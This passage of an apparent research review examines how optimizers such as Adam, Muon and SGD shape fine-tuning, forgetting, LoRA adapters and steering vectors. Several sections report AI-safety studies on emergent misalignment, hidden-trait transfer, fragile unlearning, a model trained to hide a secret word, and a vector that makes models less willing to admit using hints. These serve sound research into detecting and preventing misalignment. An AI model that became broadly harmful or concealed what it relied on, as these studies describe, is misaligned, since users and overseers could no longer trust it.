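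Their explanation starts from an approximation. Pretraining ends near a minimum of its loss, so a small weight change ΔW raises that loss by roughly

½ × average of ‖ΔWx‖² over pretraining inputs x

They then assume that ΔWx is about as large as the norms of ΔW and x allow, using the norms that suit the pretraining optimizer. Under this assumption, the model forgets less when ΔW is smaller in that optimizer's norm. Steepest descent under that norm achieves a given reduction in the fine-tuning loss with the smallest ΔW, so fine-tuning with the same optimizer causes the least forgetting.

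The argument depends heavily on the assumption about the size of ΔWx. Without it, the approximation depends only on how large the channels are and how they vary together, so sparsity has no separate effect. Outlier channels can still matter. Suppose a layer has one output and 100 uncorrelated input channels, one of typical size 10 and the rest of size 1, and that each weight's fine-tuning gradient is proportional to its channel's size. The table compares steps that lower the fine-tuning loss by the same amount.

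| Step | Average squared change in the output on pretraining data |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.255 |
| Sign descent | 0.017 |
| Smallest possible | 0.010 |

Gradient descent makes its largest change to the weight that multiplies the outlier channel, and changing that weight also disturbs the pretrained output most. Sign descent disturbs the output about one-fifteenth as much. This difference may help explain why training with SGD causes so much forgetting. It explains less about Muon, which can also reduce the dominance of a single channel when the layer has many outputs.

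Later experiments support the rule for AdamW-pretrained models. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW did on a small GPT-2 and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M. Every optimizer ran for the same number of steps, so part of the difference could come from how much each run learned.

The largest test is *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), which covered nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. It supports the rule only for models pretrained with AdamW, which consistently did better when fine-tuned with AdamW. Neither optimizer was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with Muon.

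Li and colleagues also found that the pretraining optimizer matters regardless of which optimizer is used for fine-tuning. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. Its models also had the better tradeoff between learning a new task and forgetting when pretraining data was limited, but AdamW's models had the better tradeoff when there was enough data. In math fine-tuning, AdamW's models became better at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter model.

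Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the margin by which a model ranks the correct token first. They measure this margin as the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. For example, if the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. When the ratio is higher, a disturbance of a given relative size is less likely to push a wrong token to the top. Models pretrained with Muon had the higher ratio when pretraining data were scarce, while those pretrained with AdamW had the higher ratio when data were plentiful. Li and colleagues expect this to apply to any update that changes a model's outputs. If so, the same disturbance from a steering vector could change more predictions in one base model than in another, but they didn't test steering.

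### LoRA narrows the gap

Qu and colleagues tested whether adapters reduce the harm from switching optimizers. They pretrained two models of 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned Adam's learning rate so that the models had similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text in four ways. The table shows perplexity at the best learning rate, averaged over three seeds.

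| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 14.38 | 15.13 |
| All weights, Adam | 14.84 | 14.95 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, Muon | 14.44 | 15.23 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, Adam | 14.72 | 15.18 |

In each column, the pretraining optimizer did better. After dividing perplexities by the base model's, Qu and colleagues report that LoRA shrank the gap between optimizers by 39% on the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% on the Adam-pretrained one. (The raw perplexities give 72% for the latter, because the published ratios are rounded and the gap is tiny.)

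On the Adam-pretrained model, both optimizers did worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The gap between them shrank because Adam lost more than Muon, which did only slightly worse. On the Muon-pretrained model, Adam was the mismatched optimizer, and LoRA improved its result.

Llama 2-7B was pretrained with Adam, and LoRA helped Muon, the mismatched optimizer, more than it helped Adam. On grade-school math, Muon was 4.3 points less accurate than Adam in full fine-tuning, but with LoRA its accuracy rose about two points and matched that of Adam with LoRA. In full fine-tuning on math and code, the cosine distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights was almost six times as large with Muon as with Adam. On commonsense tasks, where the two optimizers scored about the same, the distance was smaller with Muon.

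Qu and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps by limiting how much fine-tuning can disturb the pretrained weights. As this predicts, Muon's adapters got worse at high ranks on the math task, while Adam's kept improving.

A simplified version of LoRA also shows why optimizers can differ less at low rank. Suppose A is fixed and the only training input is z. At rank 1, Az is a single number, so only one B fits the example exactly, and sign descent and Muon both reach it. At rank 8, Az has eight entries and many choices of B fit, so the two optimizers can reach different ones. Training a real adapter also updates A and uses many examples, so this argument applies only loosely.

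### Whether LoRA forgets less

Qu and colleagues found that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, as did the earlier *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than LoRA. These results are compatible because the studies compared different runs. The table shows how Qu and colleagues' Llama models scored on commonsense benchmarks after math training. The original model scored 63.5%.

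| Fine-tuning method | Math accuracy | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Rank-8 LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Rank-8 LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% |

Each row uses the learning rate that was best for math. With Adam, LoRA learned less and forgot less. But full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate, and this table doesn't include those lower-rate runs.

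Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, saved models partway through training, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned model that forgot less and learned at least as much, provided that it was fine-tuned with the pretraining optimizer. When they kept only the learning rate that worked best for math, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

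With Muon, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on both measures in the table. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues either, because Muon is the mismatched optimizer for Llama 2.

The studies also measure forgetting differently. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues used the loss on held-out pretraining text, which captures small changes in every prediction. Qu and colleagues used accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks and left out two on which scores had improved after math training. A model can assign lower probability to many correct tokens without changing its benchmark answers, so the two measures may rank methods differently.

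### Similar scores can come from different features

A smaller performance gap means that switching optimizers hurts performance less with LoRA. The adapters may still use different features, since two features that coincide in the training data can support the same score. Qu and colleagues' Muon and Adam adapters had different spectra even when they performed about equally well, with a stable rank of about 6 to 7 for Muon's factors and 3 to 5 for Adam's.

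The Llama adapters may also behave differently. Their math scores are nearly identical, but Muon's adapter scored 0.8 points lower on commonsense. This could be noise, because the difference is small and the published averages over three seeds don't include a measure of spread.

To separate the effect of the pretraining optimizer from that of the fine-tuning optimizer, researchers would need to train adapters with both Adam and Muon on each of Qu and colleagues' base models, using data with two planted features. If the Adam-trained adapters relied more on one feature and the Muon-trained adapters on the other in both base models, the fine-tuning optimizer would be the more likely cause. If both adapters relied more on one feature in the Adam-pretrained model and on the other in the Muon-pretrained model, pretraining would be the more likely cause. Researchers would need several pretrained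 copies per optimizer, because two base models can also differ by chance. They would also have to compare the adapters by their effects on new prompts, since the coordinates of two separately pretrained models don't correspond and a cosine between their adapters would mean little.

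## Do the differences show in behaviour outside the training data?

Changing an optimizer or its settings can change how a model behaves outside its training data, even when the training loss stays about the same. Researchers have seen this in experiments on unlearning, model merging and the transfer of hidden traits. In several of these experiments, though, the runs may also have changed the weights by different amounts. Most of the experiments measured how the models behaved, not which features they used.

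### A general solution and a narrow one

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model could fit the medical data in at least two ways, by learning to be harmful only about medicine or by learning to be harmful in general. Unlike in the planted-feature experiments, nobody designed the data to allow both.

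Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to prevent the general solution. They trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 5,400 harmful examples from each of four domains. One method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence, computed here on the training data, measures how far the adapter has moved the model's predictions. Another method mixes in 5% harmless examples, chosen because other misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated both misaligned and coherent, first for general questions and then for held-out questions from the training domain.

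| Training data | No defense | KL penalty | Selected harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% and misalignment within the domain by 31% to 62%. This looks like a switch to the narrow solution, but it could also be a weaker version of the general one. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. Because it trained on medical questions, a weakened adapter might still push many medical answers below that threshold, but few others. The penalty can also block learning of any kind. On arithmetic problems whose symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning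 with the penalty reached 0% to 1%.

The adapters trained with added harmless examples are better evidence that a narrow solution exists. They gave about as many harmful answers within the domain as the undefended adapters, but at least 92% fewer on general questions. But the added examples changed the training loss, so we can't tell whether this solution fits the original data equally well.

Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues to explain why ordinary training finds the general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is a more stable solution and needs a smaller change to the parameters, as measured by a norm. They also found that a KL penalty suppresses general misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty brings it back.

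If that comparison used Euclidean length, another norm could reverse the ranking of the two solutions. Suppose the data can be fitted either by changing one parameter by 3 (the general solution) or by changing 16 other parameters by 1 each (the narrow one). Suppose also that the two changes can be mixed and that their effects add up.

| | General | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | 3 | 4 |
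| Largest entry of the change | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the fit under gradient descent | 64% | 36% |
| Share of the fit under sign descent | 25% | 75% |

At the same training loss, gradient descent gets most of its fit from the general solution, while sign descent gets most from the narrow one. If the general solution were the one spread over many parameters, sign descent would favor it instead. The direction of this prediction therefore depends on the sizes of the real solutions under several norms. Kaczér and colleagues' results can't test the prediction, because all their experiments used an 8-bit version of AdamW, with one run per condition.

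### General misalignment from a single example

A steering vector can also cause general misalignment. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky trained four vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make one kind of harmful code more likely on a single prompt. Dunefsky then added each vector, together with another that suppresses refusals, while the model answered eight unrelated questions. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model mentioned surveillance in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector. It never did so without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone.

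That second control matters because the anti-refusal vector had effects of its own. On a question about gender roles, for example, it made the word "nurturing" appear in 26 of 100 answers, compared with none for the unsteered model.

Dunefsky trained each vector to give the harmful code a fixed log-probability, rather than to make the code as likely as possible. This is one condition on a vector of 5,120 numbers, so the vectors that meet it typically form a surface with 5,119 dimensions. Adam and gradient descent would probably reach different points on that surface, as they did on the line in the two-parameter regression. Dunefsky describes the optimizer only as gradient descent and did not vary it. But the fixed target would suit a comparison of optimizers, since every vector that reached it would fit equally well.

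The four vectors had cosines of 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, far above the 0.014 or so typical of random vectors at this width. Cosines like these would arise if each vector had a cosine of about 0.5 with one shared direction and the vectors were otherwise unrelated. Each vector was trained on a different piece of code, so their differences don't measure how far apart the vectors from two optimizers would be on the same example.

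Dunefsky also tried one of the vectors at several strengths. At low strengths, the misaligned answers were mostly general, such as plans to suppress dissent, while at high strengths they were mostly about hacking. The same vector can look like a general solution or a narrow one, depending on its strength. If Adam produced a longer vector than gradient descent did, the two might seem to use different features even if they pointed in the same direction. This is another reason to compare vectors at equal length, or over a range of strengths.

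### Learning-rate schedules made little difference

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the learning-rate schedule can steer training away from general misalignment. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules. Some followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles.

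They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. A large gap in alignment within such a pair would suggest that the schedule had led to a different solution. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest gap was only 1.5 points out of 100. Training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84 across runs, so models that fit the bad advice more closely were generally more misaligned.

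This comparison is careful because it takes training loss into account, but it covers one model and one dataset, and the runs differed only in their schedules. Switching from Adam to gradient descent changes the relative step sizes for different parameters, which could have a larger effect than changing the schedule.

With only 24 questions, the largest gaps were 10 to 19 points, which the researchers attribute to the small number of questions. But the model answered each question 50 or 100 times, so if every run answered the same 24 questions, random variation between answers would explain only a few points. In that case, the schedules might have changed the answers to particular questions in ways that average out over a larger set. Braun's steering vectors showed a similar pattern, with prompt formats that worked about equally well on average but succeeded on different questions.

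Comparisons of misalignment also need to control for the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An optimizer that makes a model learn response length faster could therefore seem to affect misalignment when it has mainly changed answer length.

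### Unlearning that lasts

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming the rest. The removal is often shallow, and the knowledge can return when someone fine-tunes the model again or stores its weights at lower precision. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the optimizer affects how well unlearning lasts. They compared Adam with optimizers that use less information about the gradient. Some keep only the signs of the update. Others, called zeroth-order methods, estimate the gradient from the loss at randomly chosen points near the current weights instead of computing it directly.

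In one test, Lang and colleagues trained models to forget the text of books or news articles. Adam and its sign-based version produced about the same amount of forgetting, but after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, the Adam model recovered more of the text than the sign-based one. The sign-based methods had a less consistent advantage when the researchers instead retrained the models briefly on some of the forgotten material.

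Unlearning with the zeroth-order method was the most robust in both tests. But it had removed less of the target knowledge to begin with and more of the models' other knowledge, so the comparison isn't matched. A method that alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps largely avoided this tradeoff. It removed at least as much of the target knowledge as Adam did, and its unlearning was more robust than Adam's.

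Lang and colleagues also averaged the weights of pairs of unlearned models. Mixtures of an Adam model and a sign-based one kept about the same scores throughout, which suggests that both models lie in the same low-loss region, but mixtures of an Adam model and a zeroth-order one did not. The Adam and sign-based models still responded differently to rounding, so two solutions in one region can differ in ways that matter later. Singh's finding that averaging two adapters barely changed their loss therefore does not rule out such differences between them.

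Lang and colleagues suggest that taking signs makes training tolerate noise, because slightly different gradients produce the same step. This explains why gradient noise would matter less during training, but not why the finished weights should survive rounding. Larger weight changes are another possible cause, since rounding can erase small ones. In earlier work that they cite, raising the learning rate alone made unlearning more robust to rounding. Sign-based Adam doesn't shrink its steps where gradients are noisy, so at the same learning rate it may change the weights more than Adam does. Comparing models with equally large weight changes would separate the two explanations. The tests measured what the models could still recall, not which features unlearning had changed.

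### Merging models

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, found that two models can perform equally well alone but differ in how well they merge. Merging means averaging the weights of two models. It works only if the averaged model also has a low loss, so it tests how the two solutions lie relative to each other.

Pairs of image classifiers were trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and each pair was then merged into one model. With a learning rate of 0.2, the merged model was typically 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the single models. With a learning rate of 0.01, it was 0.2 points more accurate. At both learning rates, the single models were about 75% accurate and had a training loss near zero, so their accuracy and fit to the training data don't explain the difference.

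Smaller batches and more momentum also helped. The researchers combine these settings into one measure of how noisy training is:

noise = η / (B(1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and μ is the momentum coefficient. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise unchanged. Raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the noise by ten, because each gradient then moves the parameters ten times as far in total. Merging worked best at a moderate noise level. When the researchers plotted the gain from merging against this noise measure, the curves for different batch sizes lined up.

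They saw a similar effect in a two-layer language model trained with AdamW on simple stories, where both a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay made merging work better. They also merged models fine-tuned from CLIP on different tasks by adding the weight changes from each task. Merging worked best for models trained at a moderately high noise level, but these models merged less well with models trained at other noise levels. If adapters behave the same way, two adapters could each work alone but fail together because their developers used different training settings.

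These experiments match training loss closely but don't control the size of the weight change. They also change an optimizer's settings without comparing optimizers, and merging doesn't reveal which features a model uses. Still, if the learning rate alone can change the solution this much, a comparison of Adam and gradient descent should use several learning rates for each.

### Different weight changes, similar forgetting

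Muon and AdamW can change a model's weights very differently without a similarly large difference in forgetting. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), the weight changes from Muon had stable ranks of 359 to 656, compared with 5 to 19 for AdamW, when each optimizer used its best learning rate. Muon's changes were larger by Euclidean length but smaller by spectral norm, so which optimizer changed the model more depends on the measure.

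The researchers then compared forgetting with the KL divergence between the models' predictions before and after training. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, one kind of forgetting had about the same relation to KL divergence under both optimizers. Models that kept the pretraining optimizer forgot modestly less of the pretraining data at a given KL divergence. Forgetting therefore seems to have depended more on how far the predictions moved than on how many directions the weight change used. But forgetting is an average over many predictions, so two models can forget the same amount while changing different features.

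*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* compared small GPT-2 models at the same fine-tuning loss, which is a looser comparison than matching the KL divergence. Muon-based methods still caused much more forgetting than AdamW, so the gap isn't simply a result of Muon learning more of the new task. Muon may have moved the predictions on pretraining text further to reach the same fine-tuning loss. Forgetting also depended on the new data. For almost every optimizer, it was greatest after training on code or mathematics and smallest after training on text about music.

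### Hidden traits

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's text that is unrelated to that trait. The experiments on it come closest to testing whether the optimizer changes which features an adapter uses, because they measure activations as well as answers. Blank and colleagues found the same contrast between Adam and plain SGD on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B as on Qwen, again at comparable training losses.

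The students' activations support the result. Training with Adam shifted them toward the teacher's vector, while training with SGD did not. To test whether this shift caused the behavior, Blank and colleagues restored the original model's activation only along the direction the Adam-trained student had learned. This removed more than half of the trait-related behavior. At similar training losses, the two optimizers therefore produced adapters that differed along a direction known to affect behavior.

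It is less clear that the difference comes from Adam's separate step sizes. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), as in Nief and colleagues' experiments, plain SGD did transfer a trait. The 2026 paper used a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, and SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The trait may lie along a direction that hardly affects the loss on number sequences. At a low learning rate, SGD could then fit nearly everything else and stop before moving far in that direction, as it did in the regression with a nearly flat direction. Matching the training loss wouldn't reveal this, because moving further in that direction would hardly change the loss.

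Optimizers with momentum can also carry a trait forward after the data that produced it are removed. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) tested what Adam's running averages store. Xu used AdamW to train adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B with number sequences from a teacher model that favored owls, and trained matched controls with numbers from a neutral model. Xu then paused both kinds of run, copied parts of the owl run's training state into the control run, and continued training on neutral data.

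Copying only the running average of the gradients left the model's outputs and loss identical to the control's at first, because the parameters were still those of the control run. As training continued, the model's parameters and activations moved away from the control's, even though both runs now used the same data. Copying both the parameters and the average gradient reproduced almost all of the owl run's later behavior, but copying the parameters alone did not.

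A short calculation shows how this works. With β₁ = 0.9, a difference D in the average gradient becomes 0.9D on the next step, then 0.81D, and so on. If the new gradients are the same in both runs and the step sizes don't change, the total difference in movement approaches

0.9D + 0.81D + 0.729D + … = 9D

times the step size, and 57% of it arrives within eight steps. Momentum SGD stores past gradients in a similar way, and Xu found the same delayed effect with it. Plain SGD has no running average, so the trait's data can affect later training only through the parameters.

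The stored difference's effect on behavior depends on how training continues. Xu continued training from the same states in three ways and measured how much more the owl run favored owl-related answers than its matched control did. Averaged over seven seeds, the effects were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 in log-probability. Xu had designed two of the continuations to push in opposite directions, so the results with ordinary data are more informative. Over 42 continuations with different, randomly chosen data schedules, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. A calculation based on the stored difference and the planned training steps predicted the sign every time.

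In a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, the three continuations ended with almost equally large differences in training state, so the size of the differences doesn't explain the opposite signs there. Xu measured both activations and answers, but only as overall differences, and didn't identify the features behind them. The experiments also don't test which optimizer passes on a trait most strongly. They do show a limit of matched-loss comparisons, because two runs with identical parameters, and therefore identical losses, can still develop different behavior from the same later training. Researchers who train an adapter in stages should therefore report whether they reset the optimizer's running averages between stages.

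## What can be read from a trained vector or adapter?

A trained vector or adapter is good evidence of what its training data had in common, but weaker evidence of how the model represents the trained behavior, because it can also contain features that come from the format of the training examples or from the optimizer. Researchers have found directions that recur across separately trained models, which suggests that those models use them. They have also decomposed effective vectors and found mixtures of features. Separating the data's contribution from the optimizer's requires training with a second optimizer, because adding more datasets under the same one is not enough.

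### A misalignment direction that recurs

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model read the same response after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains, including code and sports. The four subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

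Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the shared subspace from its activations on every forward pass. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so misaligned answers may have fallen partly because the model learned very little.

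The subspace can't depend on the fine-tuning optimizer, because Nadaf extracted it before fine-tuning. How much fine-tuning uses it could still depend on the optimizer. Bad-advice adapters trained separately on different datasets shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with a baseline of 0.11, but this comparison was across datasets, not optimizers.

Nadaf's measurements of curvature give some reason to expect other optimizers to find the same structure. Optimizers differ most along directions where the loss is nearly flat, and the directions Nadaf measured weren't flat. A related set of directions, built from the weight changes of published misaligned adapters, had 6.9 times the total curvature of a matched random set. However, Nadaf measured how quickly the original model's behavior changes along these directions, not the curvature of the loss on the harmful data.

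Removing the same subspace from the weight gradient had no effect, with 26.6% misaligned answers compared with 26.7% in the control. The remaining weight changes could evidently still move the activations in the harmful direction. Adam may contribute to this if the removal comes before its rescaling, because the rescaling can reintroduce a component along a removed direction. For example, removing the component along (1, 2) from a gradient of (3, 1) leaves (2, −1). Keeping only the signs, as Adam's rescaling roughly does, gives (1, −1), which again has a component along (1, 2).

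Other studies also find shared structure. In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. Activations from before fine-tuning also helped predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment to attention heads. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers estimated a misalignment direction from aligned and misaligned responses. They then inserted each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured the effect along that direction. Three of the five highest-ranked head positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. The paper treats shared position and shared function as separate questions because heads in the same position can function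 differently in two models.

### Traces of the training data

The topic of a narrow fine-tune is easy to identify from the model's activations, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had become misaligned, picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, or learned to hide a secret word.

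The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They used the model itself to translate these average differences into tokens, and also added them to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. With such a difference added, for example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with something resembling a baking manual.

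To avoid relying on their own judgment, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent that did not know what the models had learned. The agent could also send each model five prompts. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences. Its descriptions were detailed enough to score at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

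The traces seem to come from a shortcut in the training data. If every example is about baking, a constant push toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the original activation along the average difference. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, as it should if the push was useful there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the three models tested. Their control used differences between the activations of two random tokens, because a random vector might lie mostly along directions the model hardly uses.

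Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces substantially, even with only one unrelated text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer scored above 2 on average for any model. Two of the three models lost little of what they had learned about the false facts, but the third, Llama 3.2 1B, lost more. The constant push is a reliable sign of what a model was trained on, but a model can learn the facts without much of it.

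This comparison did not vary the optimizer, which could affect how strong the traces are. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 0.1 on every batch, while another has an average gradient of 0.3 with noise of standard deviation 1. Gradient descent moves the second parameter three times as far as the first. Adam moves the first about 3.5 times as far as the second, because the second's gradient is much noisier. Adam amplifies small, consistent signals, such as when every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so the traces might be weaker after training with gradient descent.

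### Vectors that mix several features

Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors with Adam to improve mathematical reasoning. Training one vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed just over half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. No layers follow the last one, so the vector can only change token scores directly, and it raised the score of "To" the most. When the researchers started the original model's answers with "To", without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

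The last-layer vector for Llama 3.1-8B favored "Step" and "final" instead, though less strongly. The same tokens came up when both models were trained on a second dataset. A vector one layer earlier in Qwen had a larger effect on accuracy. Besides "To", it favored line breaks, Python comment markers, and words for processes, such as "calculations" rather than "solution". These may all help a model reason, but none of them represents reasoning in general.

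*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a second example. Researchers can add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. To improve these reports, the study trained a fixed vector at layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B on 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The main text gives the learning rate and batch size but not the optimizer.

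The researchers then read the vector with two standard tools. A sparse autoencoder linked it mainly to function words and punctuation. The logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it favors, showed a general push toward "YES" in layers 33 to 36. The results differ because the autoencoder ranks features by how much they respond to the vector, while the logit lens measures effects on the output. A feature can respond strongly and have almost no influence on the answer. The researchers therefore recommend multiplying a feature's response by its effect on the output, so that it ranks highly only if both are large.

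Tests on other tasks showed what else the vector had changed:

| | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Admits using a hint, general knowledge questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Admits using a hint, graduate science questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Notices that someone else wrote its previous answer | 36.3% | 16.1% |

The answers were also about half as long. The researchers attribute these side effects to the training examples, whose target answers were all short, confident sentences. The vector makes the model both more assertive and better at detecting injected concepts, so calling it an introspection vector would be misleading. Another optimizer might have balanced these two effects differently.

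### Why agreement across datasets is not enough

If vectors from several datasets point the same way, the most likely explanation is that the datasets teach the model something in common. But the datasets could instead share an irrelevant property, such as the difference in response length that *An Emergent Mirage* found, or the optimizer could push every vector in the same direction.

Suppose the gradient from one dataset is always proportional to (10, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient from another to (1, 10, 1, 1).

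| | Vector from dataset 1 | Vector from dataset 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 10, 1, 1) | 0.21 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.00 |

Someone who used only sign descent would conclude that the two datasets teach exactly the same feature. A causal test would seem to confirm this conclusion, because removing the first vector's direction from the second model would undo the second intervention completely. With gradient descent, the same test would leave 95% of the second vector's squared length in place.

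This example needs gradients with different large entries but the same pattern of small ones. Gradients with a few dominant coordinates could look like this, but most gradients probably don't. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, taking signs reduces agreement: two gradients with a cosine of 0.90 give sign vectors with a cosine of about 0.71. Strong agreement between vectors trained with Adam is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it can't rule out a contribution from Adam.

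Subliminal learning is a case where agreement across datasets would have been misleading. Blank and colleagues found that their students' activations shifted toward the teacher's vector for every trait in their main comparison, while students trained on neutral numbers had a cosine of only about 0.1 with those vectors. A single vector also explained most of the effect when the training data were code or paraphrased text, and for five other adapter configurations. But plain SGD reached a similar training loss in their experiments without installing the vector, although the other results alone would lead one to expect that any training method that fits the data would install it.

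Nadaf's analysis of the first training step could be used to check, with little computation, whether the optimizer affects how misalignment generalizes. Nadaf took the gradient on insecure code, replaced it with its signs to get Adam's first step, and calculated how much that step would raise the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of the groups of test prompts, the increase was larger than for the same code presented as teaching material, though the average gap was only about 7% of the increase common to both. The step for ordinary chat pointed slightly more in the direction that raises this preference than the step for insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019). Repeating the calculation with the gradient itself instead of its signs would give the corresponding results for gradient descent with almost no extra computation. If the datasets ranked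 differently, the optimizer would already be affecting generalization on the first step.

### Which quantities to compare

At rank 2 or more, a single column of B or row of A can't be read as a feature, because latent rotations change these columns and rows without changing BA. The singular values of BA also stay the same, as do its singular vectors (apart from their signs) if the singular values are clearly different.

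That condition can fail for adapters trained with Muon, which keeps the singular values of BA close together. Compare two products that differ by only about 1%:

[[1, 0], [0, 0.98]] and [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 0.98]]

The singular vectors of the second matrix are rotated 22.5 degrees from those of the first. If the diagonal entries were 3 and 1, the same small change would rotate them by only 0.3 degrees. When an adapter's singular values are close together, comparing the whole subspaces that two adapters read from and write to is therefore safer than matching their singular vectors one by one.

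Even BA can be misleading, because its singular values treat all inputs as equally likely. Suppose an adapter multiplies one feature by 1 and another by 0.1. If the first typically has a value of 1 and the second, which lies on an outlier channel, typically has a value of 100, the second contributes ten times as much to the adapter's output, even though the singular values make the first look ten times as important. Researchers can avoid this mistake by running real prompts through the model and measuring BAx, the change the adapter makes to its layer's output.

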